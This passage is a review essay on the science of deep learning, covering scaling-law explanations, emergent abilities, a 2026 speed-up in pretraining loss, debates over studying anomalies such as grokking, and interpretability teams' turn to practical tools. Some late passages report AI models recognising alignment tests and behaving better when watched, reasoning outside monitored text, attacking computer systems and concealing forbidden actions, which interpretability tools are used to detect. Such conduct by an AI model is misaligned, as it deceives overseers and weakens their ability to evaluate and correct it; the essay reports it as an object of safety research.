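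Eric Michaud and colleagues explained scaling laws by the structure of the task instead. In their account, a network learns separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.34, a network that has learned the first n skills still has a loss proportional to 1/n^0.34 from the skills it hasn't learned. Larger models have room for more skills, so their loss follows the same power law.

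A third account, from Yizhou Liu and colleagues, relies on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Two random directions in a space of w dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/w, so doubling the width halves the interference. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters, N, grows as w³. If loss is proportional to interference, it should then fall as 1/N^(1/3), an exponent of about 0.33, close to the fitted values of 0.34 and 0.35.

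The superposition account gets near the measured exponent without adjusting anything, which counts in its favor, but the exponent had already been public for three years. The other two accounts can match any exponent if their supporters choose the dimension or the skill frequencies to fit it. Reading a dimension of 12 off the scaling curve and then using it to explain the curve would be ad hoc. To avoid this, someone has to measure the dimension or the frequencies independently and predict the exponent before training the models. Sharma and Kaplan did something like this with artificial tasks whose dimension they could set, but it is harder to do with natural text.

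Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law scaling in networks trained on random walks on graphs, where the data had no explicit power law. This is evidence against any account that always needs one. Simon and colleagues think the exponents may depend on the architecture and the optimiser too, and conclude that no framework can yet predict exponents reliably across realistic settings.

### Predicting an exponent from text

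The work that has come closest is *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026). It covers models that have enough parameters and compute but a limited amount of text, and it predicts the data exponent from two properties of the text:

- Correlations between tokens weaken with distance. For tokens n places apart, the strongest correlation is proportional to 1/n^β.
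- Longer contexts make the next token easier to predict. With n previous tokens, the remaining uncertainty above its floor is proportional to 1/n^γ.

A model can use a distant token only if the training text is long enough to reveal the correlation. In a text of D tokens, random sampling produces spurious correlations of about 1/√D, so a real one stands out only if 1/n^β is larger than that. The longest usable context is therefore about D^(1/(2β)) tokens. Putting this length into the second rule gives:

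loss above the floor ∝ 1/D^(γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured a γ of 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by language models, and 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. If β were 1, a model would need four times as much text to double its usable context. On TinyStories, doubling the context would reduce the loss above the floor by about 20%.

They trained models in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA from scratch on both collections. The measured slopes closely matched the predicted ones, especially for models with long contexts. The theory also passed a stricter test than matching a single slope. It implies that the loss curves for different context lengths are the same curve, stretched by amounts that depend only on β and γ, and the measured curves coincided after rescaling.

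The prediction has no adjustable constants, but it does depend on trained models. There are too many possible contexts to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, using the one that had seen the most text. Three types of network gave consistent values on TinyStories, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is available. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks and for models with fixed features, so the theory makes risky predictions about where it stops working. The theory does not cover the exponent for model size, and nobody has shown that it holds for the much larger and more varied datasets used to train commercial models.

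### Emergent abilities

Scaling laws can forecast a model's loss without forecasting what the model will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small language models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lacked them and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, GPT-3 models could do hardly any multi-digit arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters.

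Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily, the score does not:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
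| 90% | 59% |

This explanation was post hoc, but it had obvious tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, small models scored slightly better than chance. The researchers also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large benchmark appeared under just two scoring methods. They then produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a harsh scoring method.

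Defenders of emergence have two good replies. First, the harsh score is often the one that matters, because an almost correct sum is no use to an accountant. Second, some jumps remain when the score is changed. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On certain tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold and then improved, even with smooth scores.

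A smooth overall loss curve can also hide abrupt improvements in particular skills. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found such improvements by separating the loss by type of example. We would expect this from Michaud and colleagues' account, since a sum of many small jumps at different times looks smooth.

Scoring therefore explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. Even where it does, a forecaster still needs to know how the chance of getting each digit right depends on scale, and the scaling law for the loss doesn't provide that. Researchers have extended forecasts to benchmark scores with some success, but mostly by fitting more curves.

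### The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss, the loss after a model has learned to predict text but before any later training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, called this loss log-perplexity and proposed it as a shared measure of progress on which AI companies could base safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models are below 0.8.

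In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All 13 were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

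A scaling law with fixed constants implies diminishing returns. Under the re-estimated constants, a developer who uses four times as much compute every year removes about 22% of the loss above the floor each year. No amount of compute could remove seven times that share, because it would exceed 100%. But if compute had been growing by only 20% a year, the loss above the floor would have been falling by about 3% a year, and a switch to fourfold growth would make it fall nearly seven times as fast. The formula allows for the break if compute grew unusually slowly in the earlier period. Otherwise, something such as better data or training methods must have changed the constants.

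The forum user gw (2026) defends the first possibility in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then in about March 2026 released a model that combined two years of research with compute it had not been using. gw calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. If gw is right, the fall should slow down again once OpenAI has worked through this backlog, and companies that never paused should show a weaker break or none.

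The second prediction has some support. Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic after working on the 2020 scaling laws, published the company's loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes METR's reading of that record. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A backlog at OpenAI does not explain a faster fall in Anthropic's loss.

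If research has become faster, perhaps because AI now does some of it, the fall should continue or steepen at several companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, expects progress to keep accelerating. Better training data could also be responsible. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small-scale experiment on methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that newer data had made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared benchmark scores because losses can't be fairly compared between models trained on different data. OpenAI could test the data explanation directly by training an older design on its current data.

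Some of the break may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, the loss per token would rise by about 5% for an equally good model, from 0.91 to 0.96. That would hide earlier progress and exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it could not create a break in February 2026, long after the change. Measuring the loss per character would resolve this concern. Techkoll also reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

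Another puzzle is that two indices of model capability, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in early 2026. This is partly because pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

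Techkoll describes a hypothesis from three METR researchers that could account for the puzzle. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason before answering, and that the balance between this skill and pretraining has shifted over time. Gains in one could have kept the indices rising steadily while the other did not improve. The hypothesis is post hoc but testable. If every model had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, the scores should follow the pretraining loss more closely and show the break.

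According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. His forecast specifies the loss but does not name a capability, so almost any impressive advance could seem to confirm it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

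## Does explaining anomalies one by one slow progress?

Developers relied on scaling laws for years before anyone could predict an exponent from the training text. A formula can therefore be useful before anyone explains it, which raises the question of what explanations of other surprising results are for. Jeffares and van der Schaar ask this about double descent, grokking and lottery tickets. They think researchers waste effort by treating each phenomenon as a separate puzzle, and would learn more by using the same experiments to test broad theories.

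### The argument

The argument has five premises:

1. The most popular phenomena are edge cases, so they seldom matter to people who train networks for practical purposes.
2. Deep learning researchers value research for its downstream use.
3. Narrow explanations of edge cases seldom have any such use.
4. Using the same edge cases to correct broad theories does lead to useful results.
5. Researchers can judge in advance, better than chance, which work will be useful.

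Jeffares and van der Schaar still recommend that researchers with small budgets study these phenomena, because the experiments run on modest computers, require little insider knowledge, and are often simple enough for mathematicians to analyse.

That recommendation makes it harder to claim that the work slows the field down. A student who trains a small network on modular division does not take a cluster away from language model training. The work mainly takes the student's time, which matters only if the student had something better to do. Jeffares and van der Schaar say only that such efforts "may be inefficient", which is easier to defend.

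### What the citation and conference counts show

Jeffares and van der Schaar counted citations to show how much attention the phenomena get. On 5 June 2025, Google Scholar listed 7,272 citations for the three papers that introduced double descent, grokking and lottery tickets. They also searched the papers accepted at three big conferences in 2024 for the exact phrases "double descent", "grokking" and "lottery ticket", and found at least one phrase in 149 papers at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR. These 389 papers are roughly 4% of the approximately 9,000 that the three conferences accepted that year.

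These numbers are good evidence of interest, and Jeffares and van der Schaar acknowledge that citations do not necessarily measure significance. But a paper that mentions lottery tickets once, in its survey of earlier work, counts as much as one entirely about them. A phrase search also cannot distinguish an ad hoc explanation from a test of a general theory.

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that typical papers on these phenomena ignore the practices they recommend, but they call this claim "ultimately subjective". They could have made it less subjective by giving a random 50 of the 389 papers already identified to readers who didn't know the argument, and asking them whether each paper explained one setting or tested a claim about many.

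### Whether the phenomena are really edge cases

All three phenomena seem rare in practice, at least in their original forms. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite unsuccessful attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings. They also quote Quintin Pope, who reviewed several of the main grokking papers and warned that results from their simplified domains may not carry over. Researchers have since reported delayed generalisation in language models, but only by loosening the definition of grokking.

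A phenomenon can be rare because engineers' usual settings prevent it. Engineers design bridges to avoid resonance, so bridges seldom shake apart, but resonance still matters. Weight decay and early stopping similarly hide the peak in double descent. Engineers did adopt both methods without needing a theory of the peak, as Jeffares and van der Schaar could reply, but an engineer who wants to change those settings would like to know what they prevent.

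What counts as an edge case can also change. Developers had little interest in repeating training text while new text was plentiful, but repetition matters more as new text runs short. Jeffares and van der Schaar mention work by Shikhar Murty and colleagues, who found that a network's performance on unfamiliar kinds of data can keep improving after its ordinary validation score has levelled off. Stopping training at that point would lose the improvement. Jeffares and van der Schaar present this as a broader benefit of grokking research, but it also suggests that delayed generalisation can matter in practice.

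### Usefulness, curiosity and understanding

Jeffares and van der Schaar judge research by a standard that the philosopher David Watson and colleagues call sociotechnical pragmatism. On this view, research is valuable because of its eventual effects on technology and society, and a theory with no practical implications is "little more than a formal exercise".

They cite a study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues as evidence that the field already thinks this way. The study recorded the values expressed in machine learning papers. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and generalisation in 89%, but just over half mentioned application to the real world, the only one of the three that is directly about practical use. The study recorded what authors write, which may be what they expect reviewers to like.

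An obvious objection is that some people do research out of curiosity. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that few deep learning researchers are motivated by curiosity alone, and that most want their work to be useful eventually, "even if that may come in the very long term". But almost any explanation might turn out to be useful in the very long term, so this standard rules out very little.

Their definition of usefulness is flexible in another way, since it covers fairer models as well as more accurate ones. If it also covers understanding, a correct explanation of grokking is already useful to everyone who wondered why it happens. If it doesn't, the argument will not persuade people who want understanding for its own sake. Simon and colleagues advise researchers to value understanding over benchmark scores, and they want a theory of deep learning partly because it might teach us something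 about intelligence.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that when engineers change several parts of a system at once, the final score reveals little about any one change, because some may help and others hurt. He is just as critical of theorems about idealised networks that imply nothing measurable in real ones. He would judge a paper by its central idea and by that idea's "signatures", the patterns that should appear in modern networks if the idea is right.

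One of his examples is the idea that very wide networks train like linear models with fixed features. If this carries over to real networks, their predictions should be close to the linear model's early in training, closer in wider networks, and further away as the features change. Jaehoon Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern in image classifiers in 2019 and found it. The test was informative even though the linear model predicts the rest of training poorly. A researcher can also specify such a pattern before the experiment, whereas it may take ten years to see whether an idea is useful.

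### Examples chosen with hindsight

Jeffares and van der Schaar's central claim is that narrow explanations of edge cases are seldom useful, while work on broad theories is. In support, they list the benefits of research on the three phenomena. Some of the links between the research and the benefits are doubtful, particularly for lottery tickets, but the larger problem is that they give nothing to compare the list with. Their only detailed example of a useless narrow explanation is the prime-number theory, which they made up, and they don't name a published hypothesis that led nowhere. They may have left such hypotheses out to be tactful, but without them readers cannot check how often real narrow explanations fail.

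It is also unclear who decides which explanations are broad, and when. Jeffares and van der Schaar count Prieto and colleagues' more stable softmax among the broader benefits of research on grokking, although it came from a narrow question about why some networks fail to grok. If the new softmax had helped only with modular arithmetic, the same research would have counted as a narrow explanation of an edge case. Broad explanations will always look more useful if people decide which ones are broad after finding out which ones were useful.

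Credit is also hard to assign. Jeffares and van der Schaar say that double descent played a key role in making researchers reconsider memorisation, and they cite Vitaly Feldman's theory that networks may need to memorise rare examples. For instance, a bird classifier may see only one photograph of an unusual species in training, and remembering it is the best way to recognise that species again. But Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments had already raised the question of memorisation in 2016, using ordinary networks.

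Even a perfectly accurate list of successes would not settle the matter. Suppose researchers publish 100 explanations, and someone later checks which of them proved useful:

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations published | 90 | 10 |
| Later proved useful | 9 | 3 |
| Share that proved useful | 10% | 30% |
| Years of work on each | 1 | 4 |
| Useful results per 100 years of work | 10 | 7.5 |

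These numbers are invented, but they show that the answer depends on how success is measured. Narrow explanations have three times as many successes in total and more successes per year of work, but broad explanations have a higher success rate. To find out which pattern is real, someone would have to take all the explanations from a particular year, classify them as narrow or broad without knowing what happened next, and then follow them up.

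The Stanford blog post *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends curiosity with its own list of cases in which studying the inside of networks led to better ones. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a classifier was using, which helped them find the best ImageNet classifier of the time. Later, researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. This discovery led to better designs for state space models, a rival to the transformer. These benefits are real, but the list leaves out the studies that led to nothing, so it can't show how often curiosity leads to improvements either.

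### Judging usefulness in advance

Some critics object that research is speculative and nobody can know beforehand which theories will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that a noisy estimate is better than a random one. They point out that funding bodies try to choose work that will have practical effects, and that researchers choose between questions all the time. These examples show that people make such judgements, but they don't show that the judgements are good.

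On a related question, there is some evidence that reviewers can recognise weak papers but cannot tell which good ones will matter. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. Two of the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, followed up the papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations. Rejected papers with higher scores did later receive more citations.

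Citations aren't the same as usefulness, but the result suggests that the advice to consider usefulness helps more with avoiding hopeless projects than with choosing among reasonable ones. Most researchers would reject the prime-number theory at a glance, but they would have found it much harder to predict that, among the rival explanations of grokking, the one about rounding errors would lead to a better softmax.

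### Narrow fixes for practical faults

Jeffares and van der Schaar limit their argument to edge cases. They accept that when a surprising behaviour does appear in practice, there may be "significant value" in resolving it, even if doing so gives no broader insight.

Vision transformers, which are image models that divide a picture into patches, had a fault of this kind. A few patches of plain background had strangely large internal values. Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that the models were using those patches as scratch space for other calculations. When they added a few blank inputs, called registers, for the models to use instead, the strange values disappeared and the models improved. The explanation was valuable even though it covers only one fault in one family of models.

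Jeffares and van der Schaar think their approach can help researchers choose between explanations even for practical phenomena. Their example is the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different starting weights and reliably beats a single network. One explanation is that the ensemble respects symmetries in the data that each network alone does not. Another is that it implicitly optimises a loss for the whole group. Both may be true, so an engineer might reasonably prefer whichever helps them build a better ensemble.

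### Chan's review of learning mechanics

The advice to refine broad theories assumes that broad theories will be useful. In *Quick Paper Review* (April 2026), Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the study of the Fourier circuit in grokking, reviewed Simon and colleagues' case for learning mechanics. He thought they argued more convincingly that some theory would emerge than that it would be useful or broad.

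His main complaint was that researchers in learning mechanics had mostly produced more learning mechanics, which they used to "retrodict known empirical phenomena", or explain them after the fact. He found one notable exception, rules such as muP for scaling hyperparameters, but argued that people could have discovered those by experiment or with toy models. Deep learning engineers had told him that theories from academic learning mechanics had not been useful for language models.

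He also thought the theory was less ambitious than its supporters' title suggested. Even if it succeeds, it will not reveal what algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model for dangerous behaviour.

The engineers' testimony is informal, and the simple toy argument supplies only part of muP. But the complaint about retrodiction is serious for Jeffares and van der Schaar too, because a theory can cover many settings and still do little more than fit results that were already known.

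One commenter used the lack of applications to argue for the theory. The commenter argued that theorists now understand the learning process fairly well, so if their work still explains little about the best language models, the important complexity is probably in the data. Similarly, in statistical physics, almost any collection of molecules can behave like a gas, but the strength of a piece of metal depends on the details of that piece. If researchers know which properties are general, they know where to look for an explanation of the rest.

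Chan gave three answers. First, theorists in 2016 also had sophisticated mathematics that failed to explain real networks, and the random-label experiments had already shown that a theory of generalisation must take account of what the network is learning. Second, the useful insights did not need such mathematics, and simple toy models of how networks store features had led to tools that at least one leading AI company uses. Third, if theories of learning have failed in practice, it is unclear why a theory of data should do better. Generalisation depends on the learner as well as the data, since a rock cannot learn from any amount of text.

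The third answer is the strongest. The failure of one theory is evidence for another only if the other would have predicted something different. Cagnetta and colleagues derived a scaling exponent from the statistics of text, which is a better argument for theories of data than the shortcomings of learning mechanics are.

### Chan's partial retraction

A few days later Chan wrote that he had perhaps judged deep learning theory too harshly. He had thought of muP as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang. After more reading and some conversations, he realised that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain, where Ben Poole, Samuel Schoenholz and others had studied how signals pass through very wide, untrained networks. Chan now saw a research tradition that had made cumulative progress and produced falsifiable predictions that were confirmed in practice.

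The retraction was only partial, as Chan still thought nobody was close to a theory of why oversized networks generalise, why particular architectures work and what features they learn. He also pointed out that the work on wide networks does not address the puzzles about generalisation raised by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter.

Chan's list of practical successes had not grown, but he had reason to expect more of them. If muP came out of a decade of connected work by several groups, rather than one person's stroke of genius, the same methods might well produce something else useful.

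One commenter had read about muP but could not see how it would lead to the deep understanding that AI safety needs. Chan agreed that muP was mainly useful outside safety, but said it still counted against the claim that theory had no successes. Another commenter asked whether singular learning theory had already explained generalisation. According to this theory, simple solutions take up more room in the space of possible weights, so training should tend to find them. Others replied that the theory describes an idealised learner that considers all possible weights at once, and that nobody had yet shown that gradient descent behaves the same way. One of them expected researchers to close this gap eventually.

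### Interpretability moves towards nearer-term tools

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the algorithms inside a particular network, an account Chan found missing from learning mechanics. Its most ambitious version would explain a whole network this way, but two of the best-known teams have recently moved away from that goal.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The lead author, Neel Nanda, had also led the study of the Fourier circuit.

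Their reasons came partly from their work with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved how well the autoencoders scored at reproducing the original values, but could not tell what a better score meant. They learned more by testing the features on a task. They had predicted that a classifier built from the features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

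One example they admire concerns Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. When an Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey weakened the internal signal associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. This narrow explanation of one odd result was immediately useful because people were about to rely on that result.

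One commenter objected that planning research around its likely effects discourages major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both could be right if the biggest discoveries are unpredictable and most small ones are not. A field that chose every project for its predictable benefits would then make steady progress but miss the biggest discoveries.

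Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

This is partly because a complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey also describes new demands. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to each incident. The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

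Investigating incidents means explaining anomalies one at a time, so Lindsey's team has in a sense moved towards the kind of work that Jeffares and van der Schaar criticise. But these anomalies are practical faults, which their criticism explicitly exempts. Their argument may therefore depend more on whether a phenomenon matters in practice than on whether its explanation is broad.

One of the new tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates a model's internal values into sentences. The researchers trained one copy of a language model to describe a set of internal values and another to reconstruct the values from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the values. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6,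 the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal values encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

That check is important because training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that the tool can describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the internal values led to a given sentence. It also argues more broadly that a field that judges every method by its scores will keep the methods that score well and discard the ones that produce understanding. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

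### A bet on fuller understanding

Others think these teams may be giving up too soon. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has published evidence that networks may be easier to interpret than researchers had feared. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that individual neurons in language models are sparsely active, and that short descriptions can capture what they do and predict when they will fire.

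The company's essay on the same research also reinterprets a famous anomaly, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the same crowding of features that appears in one theory of scaling laws. This broad theory led many researchers to study networks through sparse autoencoders instead of looking at the neurons directly.

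In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons. He blames ordinary faults in the model's architecture, which weak research tools made look worse. He found that the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100% after architectural improvements that designers had introduced for other reasons. The model's size and training data stayed the same.

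Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, the narrow explanation of that anomaly was correct, and the broad one led much of the field in the wrong direction. The broad explanation may still have produced useful tools. Chan gave this same work on superposition as an example of productive toy models because it led to the sparse autoencoders that at least one company uses. Anyone who judges explanations only by their downstream use would have to count superposition as a success, even if it was wrong about the network that made it famous.

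### Proposed remedies

Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend several changes that do not depend on the rest of their argument. They want researchers to compile shared catalogues of phenomena, with good code and a record of where each phenomenon does and doesn't appear. Researchers now often have to recreate a phenomenon from scratch for a new paper. A catalogue would help with problems like the one Manir and Rupa found, where an apparent difference between two kinds of network nearly vanished after they corrected the training settings. But few people will maintain a catalogue unless it helps their careers, so Jeffares and van der Schaar also want publishers to give more credit for such exploratory work.

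They also ask researchers to compare rival explanations directly, which happens too rarely. There is good evidence that such comparisons work, including Pearce and Song's comparison of the two conflicting scaling laws and Santurkar and colleagues' noise test of batch normalisation.

Preregistration requires researchers to publish their hypothesis and their plan for testing it before collecting data. The best evidence for preregistration comes from other sciences. In psychology, some journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 44% of such studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. The gap suggests that ordinary papers leave out many failures, although researchers may also choose riskier hypotheses when publication is guaranteed.

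In deep learning, preregistration would be easy to abuse. Someone who can train a small network in ten minutes can run the experiment a hundred times in private and then register a prediction. Registered predictions would be more convincing if the run were too expensive to repeat or if another group carried it out. Preregistration also suits tests of an existing hypothesis better than the open-ended exploration through which people find new phenomena.

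The last proposal is a 25-item self-evaluation checklist that covers a project from the choice of phenomenon to the final paper. Authors could satisfy some items by adding a paragraph, such as the one on whether they have "articulated a vision for future relevance". Others are harder to satisfy superficially. The prime-number theory would fail on "What predictions does my explanation make beyond this specific setup?", and the item on whether the choice of metric could be responsible for the result would have helped many early papers on emergent abilities.

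Jeffares and van der Schaar do not test whether their checklist improves research. The closest precedent is the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The share of accepted papers that came with code rose from under half to about three quarters in a year, but the rise cannot be attributed to the checklist alone because the conference had also begun to ask for code. Reviewers also saw the answers to the NeurIPS checklist, whereas researchers would assess their own answers to Jeffares and van der Schaar's.

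Diaz-Rodriguez's advice is more demanding, because it gives reviewers something to check. He asks authors to state their idea in a sentence or two, say where it applies, and name at least one way it could fail. They should also say what they will measure, what pattern they expect, and what change should make no difference. Varma and colleagues had already done much of this in 2023, when they predicted ungrokking and said that weight decay should not affect where it occurs. Diaz-Rodriguez's other examples are also well-known successes that he redescribes in his own terms. They show that good research can fit his format, but not that the format would improve other research.
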